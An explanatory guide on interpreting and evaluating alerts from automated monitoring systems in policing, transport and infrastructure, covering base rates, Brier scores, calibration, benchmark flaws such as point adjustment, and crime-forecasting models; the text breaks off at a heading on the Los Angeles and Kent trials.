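# Acting on predictions from automated monitoring systems that give no explanation or lead time

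## What an alert tells you and what it leaves out

Automated monitoring systems compare readings from cameras, vehicles, sensors and computer logs with a rule or a statistical model, and send an alert when the result crosses a threshold. Police forces, highway agencies, railways, utilities and data centres all run such systems, and a dispatcher, patrol officer, control-room operator or other person usually has to respond. Alerts are often very short, sometimes just a location and an unexplained score, and they may arrive seconds before the event or after it. Deciding whether to act, or judging later whether someone acted well, depends on a few distinctions that the wording of an alert tends to blur.

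### Forecasts, detections and anomalies

An alert can mean that an event is happening, that it is about to happen or that it has become more likely. A *forecast* is a statement, made before an event, of how likely it is at a given place and time. A police department that ranks city blocks by their chance of a burglary tomorrow night and a cloud-computing company that estimates from a hard drive's health readings whether it will soon fail both use forecasts. The Ohio Department of Transportation's *CV Safety Alert and Predictive Crash Location Integration* (2026) describes a prototype that combines speeds, hard braking, weather, road geometry and past crashes into a Road Risk Score for each stretch of highway. Because the score is a relative rating rather than a probability, an operator can see that one stretch is worse than the next without knowing whether either has a one-in-ten or a one-in-ten-thousand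 chance of a crash in the coming hour.

*Detection* means recognising an event that has already begun. In the Ohio programme, the state also receives a notice when a connected car's airbag deploys, so responders can have a location within seconds without relying on callers who misjudge the mile marker. Software that scans school camera footage for visible firearms is a detection system, and so is a pressure gauge that registers a burst water main.

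Detecting one event can serve as a warning if the event a person cares about comes later. The US Geological Survey (USGS), in *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities, and earthquake prediction?*, uses "early warning" for a notice that goes out after an earthquake starts, which gives people some distance away seconds to tens of seconds before the shaking reaches them. In November 2023, a truck on Interstate 70 near Columbus, Ohio, ran into a queue of traffic that an earlier, minor crash had caused, and six people died. Prompt detection of the first crash could have given drivers approaching the queue a warning of the second.

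An *anomaly* is a reading that departs from the normal pattern the system has learned or been given, whether or not anything is wrong. Examples include a pump vibrating at an unfamiliar frequency, a motorway nearly empty at eight on a weekday morning, and a car taking an odd route to the border.

### Why an anomaly is not yet a prediction of harm

An anomaly alert differs from a failure forecast because of how engineers build anomaly detectors. In the early statistical approach described in *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026), they build a mathematical model of normal data and test whether a new reading deviates from it, without testing whether the deviation leads to harm. *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?* (2025), a study of machine learning for running large computer systems, defines failure prediction as the use of historical data to find patterns that precede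 failures, which requires a record of past failures. In the same field, *A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that anomaly detection has become the main focus because of the inherent limitations of failure prediction. It is therefore worth asking whether anyone has connected a "predictive" system's signals to later events.

Something as routine as scheduled maintenance can produce an abnormal reading and set off an anomaly detector. *Real-time anomaly detection in base station testbeds via scalable kernel density estimation* (2026), a study of the equipment on which Nokia tests its mobile-network hardware, sorts anomalies into five categories, one of which covers conditions outside the equipment, such as maintenance windows.

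What an alert leaves out does people more harm in policing. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) reports that an algorithm flags vehicles by their origin, destination and route, and that federal agents may then ask local police to stop the car. One driver, Alek Schott, had made an overnight trip from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, for a business meeting. Sheriff's deputies held him at the roadside for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. "Nine times out of 10, this is what happens," the deputy remarked. A former agent put the programme's success rate at finding contraband at 85%, once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious, while a former official from another sector knew of no successful interdiction based on licence-plate patterns alone. None of these accounts is a measurement, and they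 can hardly all describe the same thing. Schott's route may well have been unusual, but that doesn't mean he was likely to be carrying contraband.

Turning an anomaly into a forecast requires counting how often harm follows it. For example, according to USGS, about 5% of earthquakes worldwide are followed by a larger one nearby within a week. Without such a count, a successful forecast can make a sign seem more reliable than it is. USGS's *PubTalk 1/2018 — ShakeAlert* page describes a Chinese forecast, several decades ago, based on small earthquakes and unusual animal behaviour. Many people slept outdoors and survived the large earthquake that came. But large earthquakes rarely follow that type of seismic activity, and the next large earthquake in China had no precursors and killed thousands.

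### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences

For each period it covers, such as an hour on a stretch of road or a day on a bridge, a monitoring system either gives an alert or stays silent. A period with both an alert and the event is a *hit*, one with only the event is a *miss*, one with only an alert is a *false alarm*, and one with neither is a *correct silence*.

Gun-detection cameras in American schools have produced well-known examples of both a missed gun and a false alarm, each involving software from the Virginia company Omnilert. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville killed a schoolmate and then himself. The system was running but gave no alert because, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026), the gun was not visible from where the cameras were. In October 2025, outside Kenwood High School in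 Maryland, the system mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. Four teenagers have since filed a lawsuit, which alleges that police arrived with guns drawn, ordered them to their knees and handcuffed them, although the original alert had already been cancelled (Matthews, *What is Omnilalert?*, 2026).

Four measures summarise how often each outcome occurs:

- Sensitivity is the share of real events that came with an alert: hits ÷ (hits + misses).
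- The false-alarm rate is the share of uneventful periods in which the system gave an alert: false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences).
- Precision is the share of alerts that a real event followed or accompanied: hits ÷ (hits + false alarms).
- The false-alarm ratio is the share of alerts with no event behind them: false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms), which equals one minus precision.

Sensitivity depends on which events are counted. Omnilert told Undark that nobody had brandished the Antioch weapon within view of the cameras running its software. The system therefore missed nothing that day if only guns in view count, but it missed one event if school shootings count.

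Reports often confuse the false-alarm rate, precision and the false-alarm ratio, and even specialists mix up the names. *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on American weather warnings, gives the national "false alarm rate" for tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76 but defines it as the fraction of forecast events that did not occur, which is the false-alarm ratio. It means that about one tornado warning in four came true. A false-alarm rate of 0.76 would mean that forecasters had issued warnings in about three-quarters of all the periods without a tornado, which would be absurd. A *CORRIGENDUM* (2009) to the paper, headed "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?", also notes that the paper laid out the table of four outcomes the opposite way from standard practice.

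### How the base rate changes what an alert means

Suppose an event occurs in one period out of every 1,000. This is its *base rate*, the frequency that holds before anyone considers an alert. Suppose too that a system has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Those sound like the figures of a good system, and it is tempting to conclude that an alert from it is probably right. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a different answer:

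precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

= (0.9 × 0.001) ÷ [(0.9 × 0.001) + (0.05 × 0.999)] ≈ 0.018

About 1.8% of alerts correspond to a real event, because 100,000 periods contain only 100 events and 99,900 uneventful periods in which the system can raise a false alert. The table compares this with the same system at a base rate of one in 20.

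| Over 100,000 periods | Base rate 1 in 1,000 | Base rate 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 90 | 4,500 |
| Misses | 10 | 500 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 4,750 |
| Correct silences | 94,905 | 90,250 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 48.6% |
| False-alarm ratio | 98.2% | 51.4% |

The system is the same in both columns. An alert multiplies the odds of the event by 18 (0.9 divided by 0.05), but the odds start at 1 to 999 in one column and 1 to 19 in the other. A recipient who does not know the base rate therefore cannot tell how likely the event is after an alert, even from a good system. A precision figure from a trial in which events were common also does not apply where they are rare.

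The term "false-alarm ratio" has two definitions that can give very different results. The Japan Meteorological Agency uses the usual one, false alarms divided by alerts, but notes that the denominator is sometimes the total number of periods. For the rare event in the table, the usual definition gives 98.2% and the variant gives 5.0%.

Raising the sensitivity barely helps when events are rare. Even 100% sensitivity would raise precision in the left-hand column only to 2.0%. To make half the alerts correct, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.09%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson likewise concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate limits the performance of software that watches for computer break-ins. Larger systems also produce more false alerts. The school district in the Kenwood case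 connected its system to more than 7,000 cameras, and if each camera produced a false alert only once in 1,000 days (an invented figure), the district would still get about seven a day.

An alert with a 1.8% chance of being correct can still be useful. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly when most are false, but ignoring signals makes the system useless. The forecast-verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, says that deliberately over-forecasting a rare event may be justified where a miss would have very serious consequences, as with fog at an airport. A 1.8% alert might justify checking a camera but not sending an armed response; where to set such thresholds depends on how much harm a needless response or a missed event would do. The absence of an alert is also informative. In the left-hand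 column, it lowers the chance of an event from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500.

### Missing reasons and missing time

A recipient who knows all these numbers may still lack an *explanation*, meaning information about which inputs or causes produced the alert, and *lead time*, the interval between the alert and the event. Whether the recipient can act in time depends on the *usable time*, which is the lead time minus the time it takes to send the alert, decide and complete the protective action. If an alert is issued 30 seconds before the event, and sending it takes 5 seconds, deciding takes 10 and closing a valve takes 20, the usable time is minus 5 seconds and the valve closes too late.

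If an alert gives no reason, the recipient cannot tell which remedy fits. A high-temperature alert from a pump may come from a worn bearing, a blocked cooling line or a broken thermometer on a pump that is working properly, and each calls for a different repair. Better software will not always supply the reason, because sometimes no trustworthy explanation exists. *Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability* (2026) found that detecting trouble carried over to different workloads more robustly than diagnosing it, and that models could not reliably diagnose types of failure absent from their training.

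Without lead time, the recipient cannot check the alert or prepare for the event. Waiting for a clearer signal uses up lead time. For example, WHYY's *Here's the most thorough explanation yet for the train derailment* reports that before the 2023 derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, a trackside detector measured one wheel bearing at 38 degrees Fahrenheit above the surrounding air. The next detector, 11 miles on, measured 103 degrees above. The last, 19 miles further, measured 253 degrees above, which was the most convincing reading but left the least time to act.

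The missing explanation and the missing lead time also make each other worse. Step Change in Safety's *Human Factors* guidance divides alarm handling into detection, diagnosis, planning and action, all of which must fit within the time available. An operator who has to diagnose the problem unaided uses up some of that time.

Ohio's road score comes close to giving operators both reasons and time to act. It shows which factors weigh most at that moment, so on an icy day the operator can see that weather counts for more than the crash history of that stretch. The operator may have time to lower a variable speed limit or send out a safety patrol. The hard decision is whether the risk is high enough to justify the disruption. A factor that weighs heavily in the model need not be a cause, however. For example, a bad crash history raises the score without showing why the crashes happened.

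Some alerts come with a clear reason but leave little time to act. An earthquake early warning has an obvious cause and gives people only seconds. A gun alert can include footage and an enlarged image of the suspected weapon, which is about as good a reason as a camera can provide, but the Antioch gunman fired ten shots in 17 seconds. Deciding whether to spend any of those seconds on checking is hard, and people can do it sensibly only in advance. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists among its principles that every alarm should have a defined response and leave operators enough time to carry it out. Acting quickly can also be dangerous. If the Kenwood complaint is accurate, officers arrived with guns drawn even though somebody had already cancelled the alert.

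HSE notes that staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion and fires at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994. Five hours is a long time to act if staff know what the problem is. If they don't, the hard decisions are where to look, which remedy to try and when to stop looking. These decisions are much easier when one remedy covers every cause. For example, a technician who learns that a hard drive will probably fail next week can copy the data and replace the drive without finding out why.

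Some alerts give neither reasons nor lead time, such as a monitor that goes red as a server stops responding, or a vague tip to police about a vehicle already on the road. In February 2025, an officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped a delivery driver named Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo at the request of Border Patrol, which had said his truck could contain contraband. Tau and Burke report that the search found none, that the officer arrested him anyway over the thousands of dollars in cash he was carrying, and that prosecutors never brought charges. The truck's owner puts his legal costs at $20,000. An officer in that position has little chance to seek *corroboration*, which is evidence that the alerting system did not already use, and no way to judge how strong the tip is. That makes it hard to decide whether to act, and just as hard to decide that the matter is over once a search has found nothing.

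## Checking forecasts against what happened

The officer in Kingsville could have judged how strong the tip was if somebody had kept a record of earlier tips and what came of them. Checking an alerting system is mostly this kind of record-keeping. It needs care because small choices about what to count can make a worthless system look excellent, and the people making those choices often built the system.

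### The order of work

1. Write down what counts as the event, which area and time window each forecast covers, and how close an alert must come to an event to count as a hit. Do this before looking at any results.
2. Log every forecast before anyone knows the outcome, with a time stamp and the software version. Log the quiet periods too.
3. Choose a simple comparison forecast, such as the average rate for that place and hour over the past two years.
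4. Score the system and the comparison forecast on the same periods.
5. Check calibration, meaning whether events given 10% happen about one time in ten.
6. Repeat the check whenever the sensors, the data feeds or the software change.

Anyone who defines a correct prediction after seeing the results can usually find a definition that makes the system look good. The rule for matching alerts to events should count an alert as a miss if it leaves no time to act.

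Periods without alerts need to be checked as carefully as the alerts themselves. If a water company digs up pipes only where its software raised an alert, its records will include hits and false alarms but almost no misses, so the software's sensitivity will look nearly perfect. Outcome records also have gaps. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026), a study of Texas police crash reports, describes a long line of research which found that police files missed crashes and injured people, and that reports on the standard form omitted contributing factors far more often than they included factors that had played no part. An apparent false alarm may therefore have been followed by a crash that nobody reported. It is also possible that a patrol responded to the alarm and prevented a crash.

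### The Brier score

The usual score for yes-or-no forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, a perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

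No forecast scores better on average than the true probability, a property that statisticians call *proper*. If the true chance of an event is 10%, a forecaster who says 10% can expect a score of 0.09, one who says 30% can expect 0.13, and one who says 0% can expect 0.10. Published scores don't all use the same scale. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026), a theoretical paper on proper scores, adds up the squared gaps for the event and for its absence, which doubles the score for a yes-or-no forecast.

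Suppose that each morning, software estimates the chance that a particular pump will trip that day. Over 20 mornings, it outputs only three different probabilities.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events | Observed frequency | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 40% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 1.40 |
| All | 20 | 5 | 25% | 3.30 |

In the 80% row, the three days with a trip contribute (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 each and the two days without one contribute 0.8² = 0.64 each, for a total of 1.40. The sum over all 20 days is 3.30, so the Brier score is 3.30 ÷ 20 = 0.165.

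That number mixes several things together, and it is possible to separate them. Group the forecasts by stated probability, and let n be the number in a group, p the probability stated, f the frequency observed in the group and F the frequency over all forecasts. Then:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = (1/N) × Σ n(p − f)². This is the penalty for stating probabilities that differ from the observed frequencies. Despite the name, lower is better.
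- Resolution = (1/N) × Σ n(f − F)². This is the credit for sorting days into groups that really do differ in risk.
- Uncertainty = F(1 − F). This depends only on how common the event is, and no forecaster can change it.

For the pump, reliability is (10 × 0 + 5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.04) ÷ 20 = 0.02, resolution is (10 × 0.0225 + 5 × 0.0025 + 5 × 0.1225) ÷ 20 = 0.0425, and uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.02 − 0.0425 + 0.1875 = 0.165, as before.

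Foster and Hart combine the last two terms into one they call refinement, which is uncertainty minus resolution, or 0.145 here. They show that this is the best score possible from relabelling the same groups with better probabilities. Perfect relabelling would therefore lower the pump software's score by only 0.02. Any further improvement would need information that better distinguishes risky days from safe ones.

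Calibration alone is of little use. Software that gave a 25% forecast every morning would have been perfectly calibrated over these 20 days but useless for deciding which day to send a mechanic. Foster and Hart also cite a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the outcomes. A vendor's claim that a system is "well calibrated" is therefore a good reason to ask about its resolution.

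### Skill against a simple comparison

Whether 0.165 is any good depends on what an easy alternative would have scored. The *skill score* makes that comparison:

skill = 1 − (system's Brier score ÷ comparison forecast's Brier score)

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the comparison, and a negative value is worse. Forecasting 25% every day would have scored 0.1875, so the pump software has a skill of 1 − 0.165 ÷ 0.1875 = 0.12.

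Nobody knew the 25% in advance, though. If the previous year's rate was 15%, a forecaster relying on it would have scored 0.1975. Against that forecast, the software's skill is 0.16, so it looks better even though its forecasts haven't changed. Choosing the comparison beforehand prevents anyone from picking a weak one afterwards. The comparison should be the best simple method that staff could have used, such as a rate for each pump and season.

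For rare events, the raw Brier score is nearly meaningless without this step. If an event happens in one period out of 1,000, a system that predicts 0.1% every time scores about 0.001, which looks close to perfect but requires no forecasting skill.

### Reliability diagrams and recalibration

A *reliability diagram* plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis, with one point per group. A perfectly calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. The pump software has points at (10, 10), (40, 20) and (80, 60). The last two are below the diagonal, so the software overstated the risk on the days it rated as dangerous. A good diagram also shows the number of forecasts in each group, because a point based on five forecasts can be far off by chance.

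Researchers often reduce the diagram to a single number, the *expected calibration error*, which is the average distance between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by group size. For the pump it is 0.10. The number depends on how the analyst groups the forecasts, as Rafe and Das note, so two published values are comparable only if the analysts grouped forecasts the same way.

*Recalibration* means learning a correction from past forecasts and outcomes and applying it to new forecasts. There are two standard methods. Isotonic regression replaces each stated probability with an observed frequency, subject to the rule that a higher original score never receives a lower corrected one. Where the observed frequencies break that rule, it pools neighbouring groups until they comply. For the pump it would turn 40% into 20% and 80% into 60%. Logistic regression fits a smooth curve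 with two adjustable numbers:

log[q ÷ (1 − q)] = a + b × log[p ÷ (1 − p)]

Here p is the original probability and q is the corrected one. The number a shifts all the forecasts up or down, and b spreads them apart or pulls them together. The logistic method is usually safer when events are few, because it has only two numbers to estimate. Isotonic regression can fit an oddly shaped error if there is enough data. Either method can also turn a relative rating, such as Ohio's Road Risk Score, into a probability if somebody has matched past ratings with crashes.

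The correction can make a large difference. Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, tested a system that uses microphones on a car to warn of vehicles hidden behind buildings at blind junctions. Isotonic regression cut its expected calibration error from 0.167 to 0.034. They fitted the correction on some recordings and measured the error on others, which matters because a correction tested on the data that produced it will always look good. Rafe and Das had software read Texas crash reports and give a probability that each report mentioned a particular circumstance. The probabilities ranked the reports well but overstated how common the circumstances were, and recalibration against human readers' judgments reduced the error by a factor of 3.3. (This was a test of classifying past reports, not of forecasting crashes, but the arithmetic is the same.)

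Rafe and Das also found a limit in their software. It reported probabilities to two decimal places, but several of the circumstances had a probability below 0.01, the smallest step it could express. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance, such software can report only 0% or 1%, and 1% is ten times too high. A system bought to forecast rare events should report more decimal places.

Recalibration can also change how two systems compare. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) compared AI and physics-based wind-speed forecasts from Europe's medium-range weather centre at more than 9,000 stations. Before recalibration, the physics-based forecasts were substantially better. Recalibration improved both and narrowed the gap considerably. If only one of two systems has been recalibrated, the difference between them may therefore mostly reflect the recalibration.

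### What a handful of events can show

Suppose 100 alerts have gone out and the event followed three of them. The best estimate of precision is 3%, but the exact 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that record, runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. An event probability of 1% per alert and one of 8% both fit this record, although a dispatcher might treat the two very differently. With 30 events in 1,000 alerts, the estimate is still 3%, but the interval narrows to about 2.0% to 4.3%. The width of the interval relative to the estimate depends mainly on the number of events, so it can remain large even after many alerts if few events followed.

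The apparent overconfidence in the pump table could easily be luck. The pump tripped on three of the five days when the software stated 80%, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. One trip in five days is compatible with anything from 0.5% to 72%. A correction fitted to these 20 days might therefore make the next 20 forecasts worse.

These intervals also assume that the alerts are independent. If 40 of the 100 alerts came from one ice storm, they count as far fewer than 40 separate tests, so the interval should be even wider.

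### Why accuracy and the ROC curve flatter

*Accuracy* is the share of all periods in which the system was right, whether it gave an alert or stayed silent. With one event in 1,000 periods, a system that never gives an alert is 99.9% accurate. The system from the earlier base-rate example, with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate, is 95.0% accurate, so judging by accuracy alone would favor switching it off.

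The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is more informative but has a related weakness. It shows how sensitivity and the false-alarm rate change together as the threshold moves. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen period with an event scores higher than a randomly chosen period without one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Neither axis depends on the base rate. If that same system has only one threshold, the area under its curve is 0.925 whether events occur once in 1,000 periods or once in 20, although an alert is far more likely to be right in the second setting.

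A precision–recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call recall. Random guessing gives an area under this curve roughly equal to the base rate, which is close to zero for rare events. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) compares ROC and precision–recall curves on 250 data series, in which anomalies typically took up about 0.34% of the readings. Using the best of six real detectors for each series, it found a median area of 0.99 under the ROC curve, which suggests that the problem is solved, but only 0.51 under the precision–recall curve.

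Lyu also tested what happens when somebody tries many random detectors and reports only the best. A single random detector came within 10% of the best real detector's ROC area on 4% of the series, and the best of 41 did so on 60%. When precision–recall area was used instead, the best of 41 came that close on only 8% of the series, though on another collection of data a precision–recall measure reached 25%. The study is a single-author preprint, and Lyu chose the six real detectors, but the results give buyers a reason to ask how many versions the developers tried before choosing the one they advertise.

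### Loose matching in space and time

Events rarely occur at exactly the forecast place and time, so some tolerance is reasonable. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, point out that detectors examine data in short stretches and may place their flag at the start, middle or end of a stretch, so a rule with no tolerance can penalize a detector just for where it places the flag.

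Random guesses can score well if a hit is defined too loosely in place and time. In a hypothetical city where burglaries happen independently at a rate of one per square kilometre every ten days, an alert for a random square kilometre on a random day has about a 10% chance of being followed by a burglary there that day. If a burglary anywhere in the surrounding nine square kilometres within three days also counts as a hit, the expected number of burglaries rises to 2.7. The random alert then has a 93% chance of a hit, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that figure.

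The remedy is to score random alerts under the same rule. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) borrows a correction that researchers already use when they compare ways of grouping data:

adjusted score = (score − expected random score) ÷ (perfect score − expected random score)

If a burglary system achieves 95% precision under the loose rule and random alerts achieve 93.3%, its adjusted score is (0.95 − 0.933) ÷ (1 − 0.933), or about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Where events cluster, the random alerts should cluster in the same neighbourhoods and hours. Otherwise, the system gets credit just for issuing alerts where and when events are common.

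The rule must also specify how to count repeated alerts for one event. A burst main that sets off 12 alerts could count as one hit or 12, and the choice has a large effect on precision. *Conformal k-NN Anomaly Detector for Univariate Data Streams* (2017) describes one way to handle this, used in a benchmark by the software company Numenta. The benchmark's designers drew a window around each event and gave credit only for the earliest detection inside it, with more credit for earlier detections. They counted every detection outside the windows as a false alarm.

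### Point adjustment

Loose matching has inflated results most in research on anomaly detectors, the kind of software behind many infrastructure alerts. These detectors score each moment in a stream of readings, and a fault may last for hours. Under *point adjustment*, if the detector flags even one moment of a fault, the evaluator credits it with detecting every moment of that fault.

Under this rule, a detector that flags any minute of a fault gets credit for the whole fault. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) explains that one alert during a fault may be enough for a timely reaction, so it seems harsh to penalise a detector for not repeating the alert. But the rule makes long faults easy to detect by chance. A detector that ignores its sensors and flags 1% of minutes at random has a 95% chance of flagging at least one minute of a 300-minute fault, and it then gets credit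 for all 300.

Researchers commonly report the *F1 score*, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1 (twice their product divided by their sum). In 100,000 minutes of readings with ten such faults, the random detector correctly flags about 30 faulty minutes and wrongly flags about 970 normal ones, for an F1 score of about 0.015. Point adjustment credits it with about 2,850 faulty minutes and leaves the false flags at 970, which raises F1 to about 0.84.

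*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2021) showed that this happens on real data. The researchers gave random scores to five standard datasets. With point adjustment, the random scores reached F1 values between 0.80 and 0.97 and beat every published method in the comparison on four of the five datasets. Without it, they reached between 0.08 and 0.23. The field had therefore reported years of progress using a measure that could not distinguish a detector from random scoring.

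Point adjustment still matters to anyone reading a recent paper or sales document. *CRAFTIIF* (2026), which presents a new detector, reports F1 with and without it. The adjustment raises the score from 0.295 to 0.898 on SMAP, a set of spacecraft readings, and from 0.336 to 0.862 on PSM, a set of server data. On a third dataset, CalIt2, it doesn't change the score. Because the effect varies by dataset, a reader can't correct an adjusted score by a standard amount and needs the unadjusted one.

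*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) reviews several stricter rules. One gives credit only if the detector flags a fault within a few moments of its start. With a ten-minute limit, the random detector's chance of credit for each fault falls from 95% to about 10%. Another, from Kim and colleagues, requires the detector to flag a set percentage of the episode. Where a single warning is enough, the review recommends a composite score, which counts sensitivity by episode and precision by moment. The random detector would then have 95% sensitivity and 3% precision, for a score of about 0.06, which seems about right given that nearly all its alarms are false.

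### Flawed test data and the current benchmarks

A year earlier, Wu and Keogh had objected to the datasets rather than the scoring. Many of the anomalies were trivially easy to find. Wu and Keogh could solve 316 of the 367 series in a popular Yahoo collection with a single line of code. Some datasets had an implausible number of anomalies. In others, the recordings ended when the equipment failed, so a program that always flagged the last reading was very likely to be right.

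Wu and Keogh also found many wrong labels. A widely used record of New York taxi demand had five official anomalies, but they identified at least seven more events that deserved the label just as much, including Independence Day and a large street protest. The spike in demand labelled as the New York marathon was caused by the clocks changing that day. A detector that found all of the unlabelled events and none of the official ones would have scored zero. The same errors can occur in an agency's own test data, particularly if the labels come from maintenance logs that staff filled in for other reasons.

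The main current benchmark, TSB-AD, is an attempt to fix both sets of problems. It contains 1,070 inspected series from 40 datasets, according to *LEAP* (2026). *LLM-Generated Feature Pools for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) says its single-sensor track covers fields including facilities, sensors and traffic. Developers tune their detectors on one group of series and report results on another, which has 350 single-sensor and 180 multi-sensor series according to *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026). The main measure, VUS-PR, averages the area under the precision–recall curve over a range of time tolerances, so developers can't choose the tolerance that gives them the best score.

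Scores are much lower under these conditions. *LEAP* lists a best result of 0.48 out of 1 for the multi-sensor series, and warns that small differences between methods mean little because the results come from different implementations. On a separate benchmark of 19 datasets, *CRAFTIIF* reports 0.463 for its own detector and 0.329 for the best earlier one, a simple statistical method that long predates deep learning. Anomalies make up 38% of that benchmark's SMAP data, so random scores would get about 0.38 there, and *CRAFTIIF*'s 0.465 is a modest improvement on guessing. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* concludes that it is still unclear which detectors perform best, largely because of flawed evaluation. A high leaderboard rank is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work at a particular pumping station, and a trial there is better evidence.

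### Counting false alarms by the hour

A false-alarm rate of 5% means little to an operator until somebody converts it into alarms per hour or shift:

false alarms per shift = uneventful periods per shift × false-alarm rate

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a system that assesses one stretch of road every hour gives 0.4 false alarms in an eight-hour shift. Assessing it every minute gives 24, and every second gives 1,440. Limiting a system that decides every second to one false alarm per shift would require a rate of about 0.0035%. Monitoring 200 stretches of road at the same rate multiplies the number of false alarms by 200. Software often merges consecutive flags into one alarm, which lowers the total, so the safest way to find the number is to run the system on data from quiet periods and count the alarms an operator would hear.

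Xu and Sankar tested their blind-junction system on recordings they had held back from calibration. They had set the threshold so that no more than 1% of the short time windows in hazard-free calibration recordings would produce a false warning, but the system still gave 58 false alarms per hour on the held-back recordings. Limits of 2% and 5% produced 107 and 262 per hour.

These false alarm rates are rough because the hazard-free recordings lasted only 0.103 hours in total, or about six minutes. The rate of 58 per hour comes from six alarms, so one more or fewer would change it by almost ten. The rate of 107 per hour comes from 11 alarms, and Xu and Sankar give it a 95% interval of 19 to 214. The car was also standing at a junction throughout, so the rates don't describe ordinary driving. But even 19 per hour is a false alarm about every three minutes, so the conclusion that a small percentage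 can mean a great many alarms still holds.

A report of false alarms should also give the sensitivity and lead time. The earlier detector that Xu and Sankar used for comparison gave 350 false alarms per hour, but it caught all 42 hidden vehicles, on average 2.29 seconds before they came into view. At the 2% limit, the new system caught 88% of them, an average of 1.69 seconds ahead. It gave fewer false alarms partly because it missed some vehicles and warned later.

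Xu and Sankar's further tests show why the whole check has to start again after a change. When they kept the vehicle-sound recogniser and set the threshold using four junctions, the system worked almost as well at a fifth. When they also retrained the recogniser without any recordings from the junction under test, detection fell to 76% and false alarms rose to 282 per hour, and at one junction the system caught only one vehicle in six. In a moving car, the system caught 29% at its 2% limit. Conditions can also change when nobody has touched the equipment, for instance with the seasons. Weather forecasters deal with this by refitting their corrections on a moving window of recent days. Kocsis and Baran note that the window has to be long enough to give stable estimates. Crashes and pipe bursts are much rarer than wind-speed readings, so a long enough window may take years to fill, and the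 agency may well have replaced the sensors by then.

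## How well crime can be forecast

Software can rank small areas by how likely they are to have a reported crime during the next shift much better than chance. A forecast that a crime will occur in any one area will usually be wrong, because most shifts pass without a reported crime even in high-crime areas. Published success rates for this kind of software range from 0.1% to 90%, in large part because evaluators counted different things.

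### What the software computes

Crime is concentrated in a few places, and those places change slowly. The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology, cites a Seattle study in which half of the reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks. Risk also rises briefly near a recent offence, especially a burglary. *Evaluation of the MPS Predictive Policing Trial* (Bryant, Azhar and colleagues, 2015), a study for London's Metropolitan Police, cites research on the San Fernando Valley in Los Angeles, where more than 100 burglaries between 2001 and 2005 took place within three hours and 200 metres of an earlier one.

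The *self-exciting* model combines the two patterns. It comes from earthquake research, where its full name is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model. Each small box on the map gets an expected rate of crime:

rate in box n at time t = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the box's long-run background rate. The sum runs over earlier crimes in the box, and tᵢ is the time of each one. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off directly, and ω determines how quickly the effect fades.

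Suppose a box has one background crime every 100 days, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day (all invented figures). Just after a burglary, the expected rate triples from 0.01 to 0.03 crimes a day, which is still only about a 3% chance of a crime that day. The rate falls to about 0.017 after ten days and is nearly back to normal after a month.

To fit the model, the software estimates the probability that each past crime was an "aftershock" of an earlier one, uses those probabilities to re-estimate μ, θ and ω, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. "Aftershock" is only a statistical description. The same burglar may have come back, or the street may have been an easy target that month. The formula does not separate these possibilities, so an officer who receives a box on a map learns nothing about the cause.

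### The Los Angeles and Kent trials

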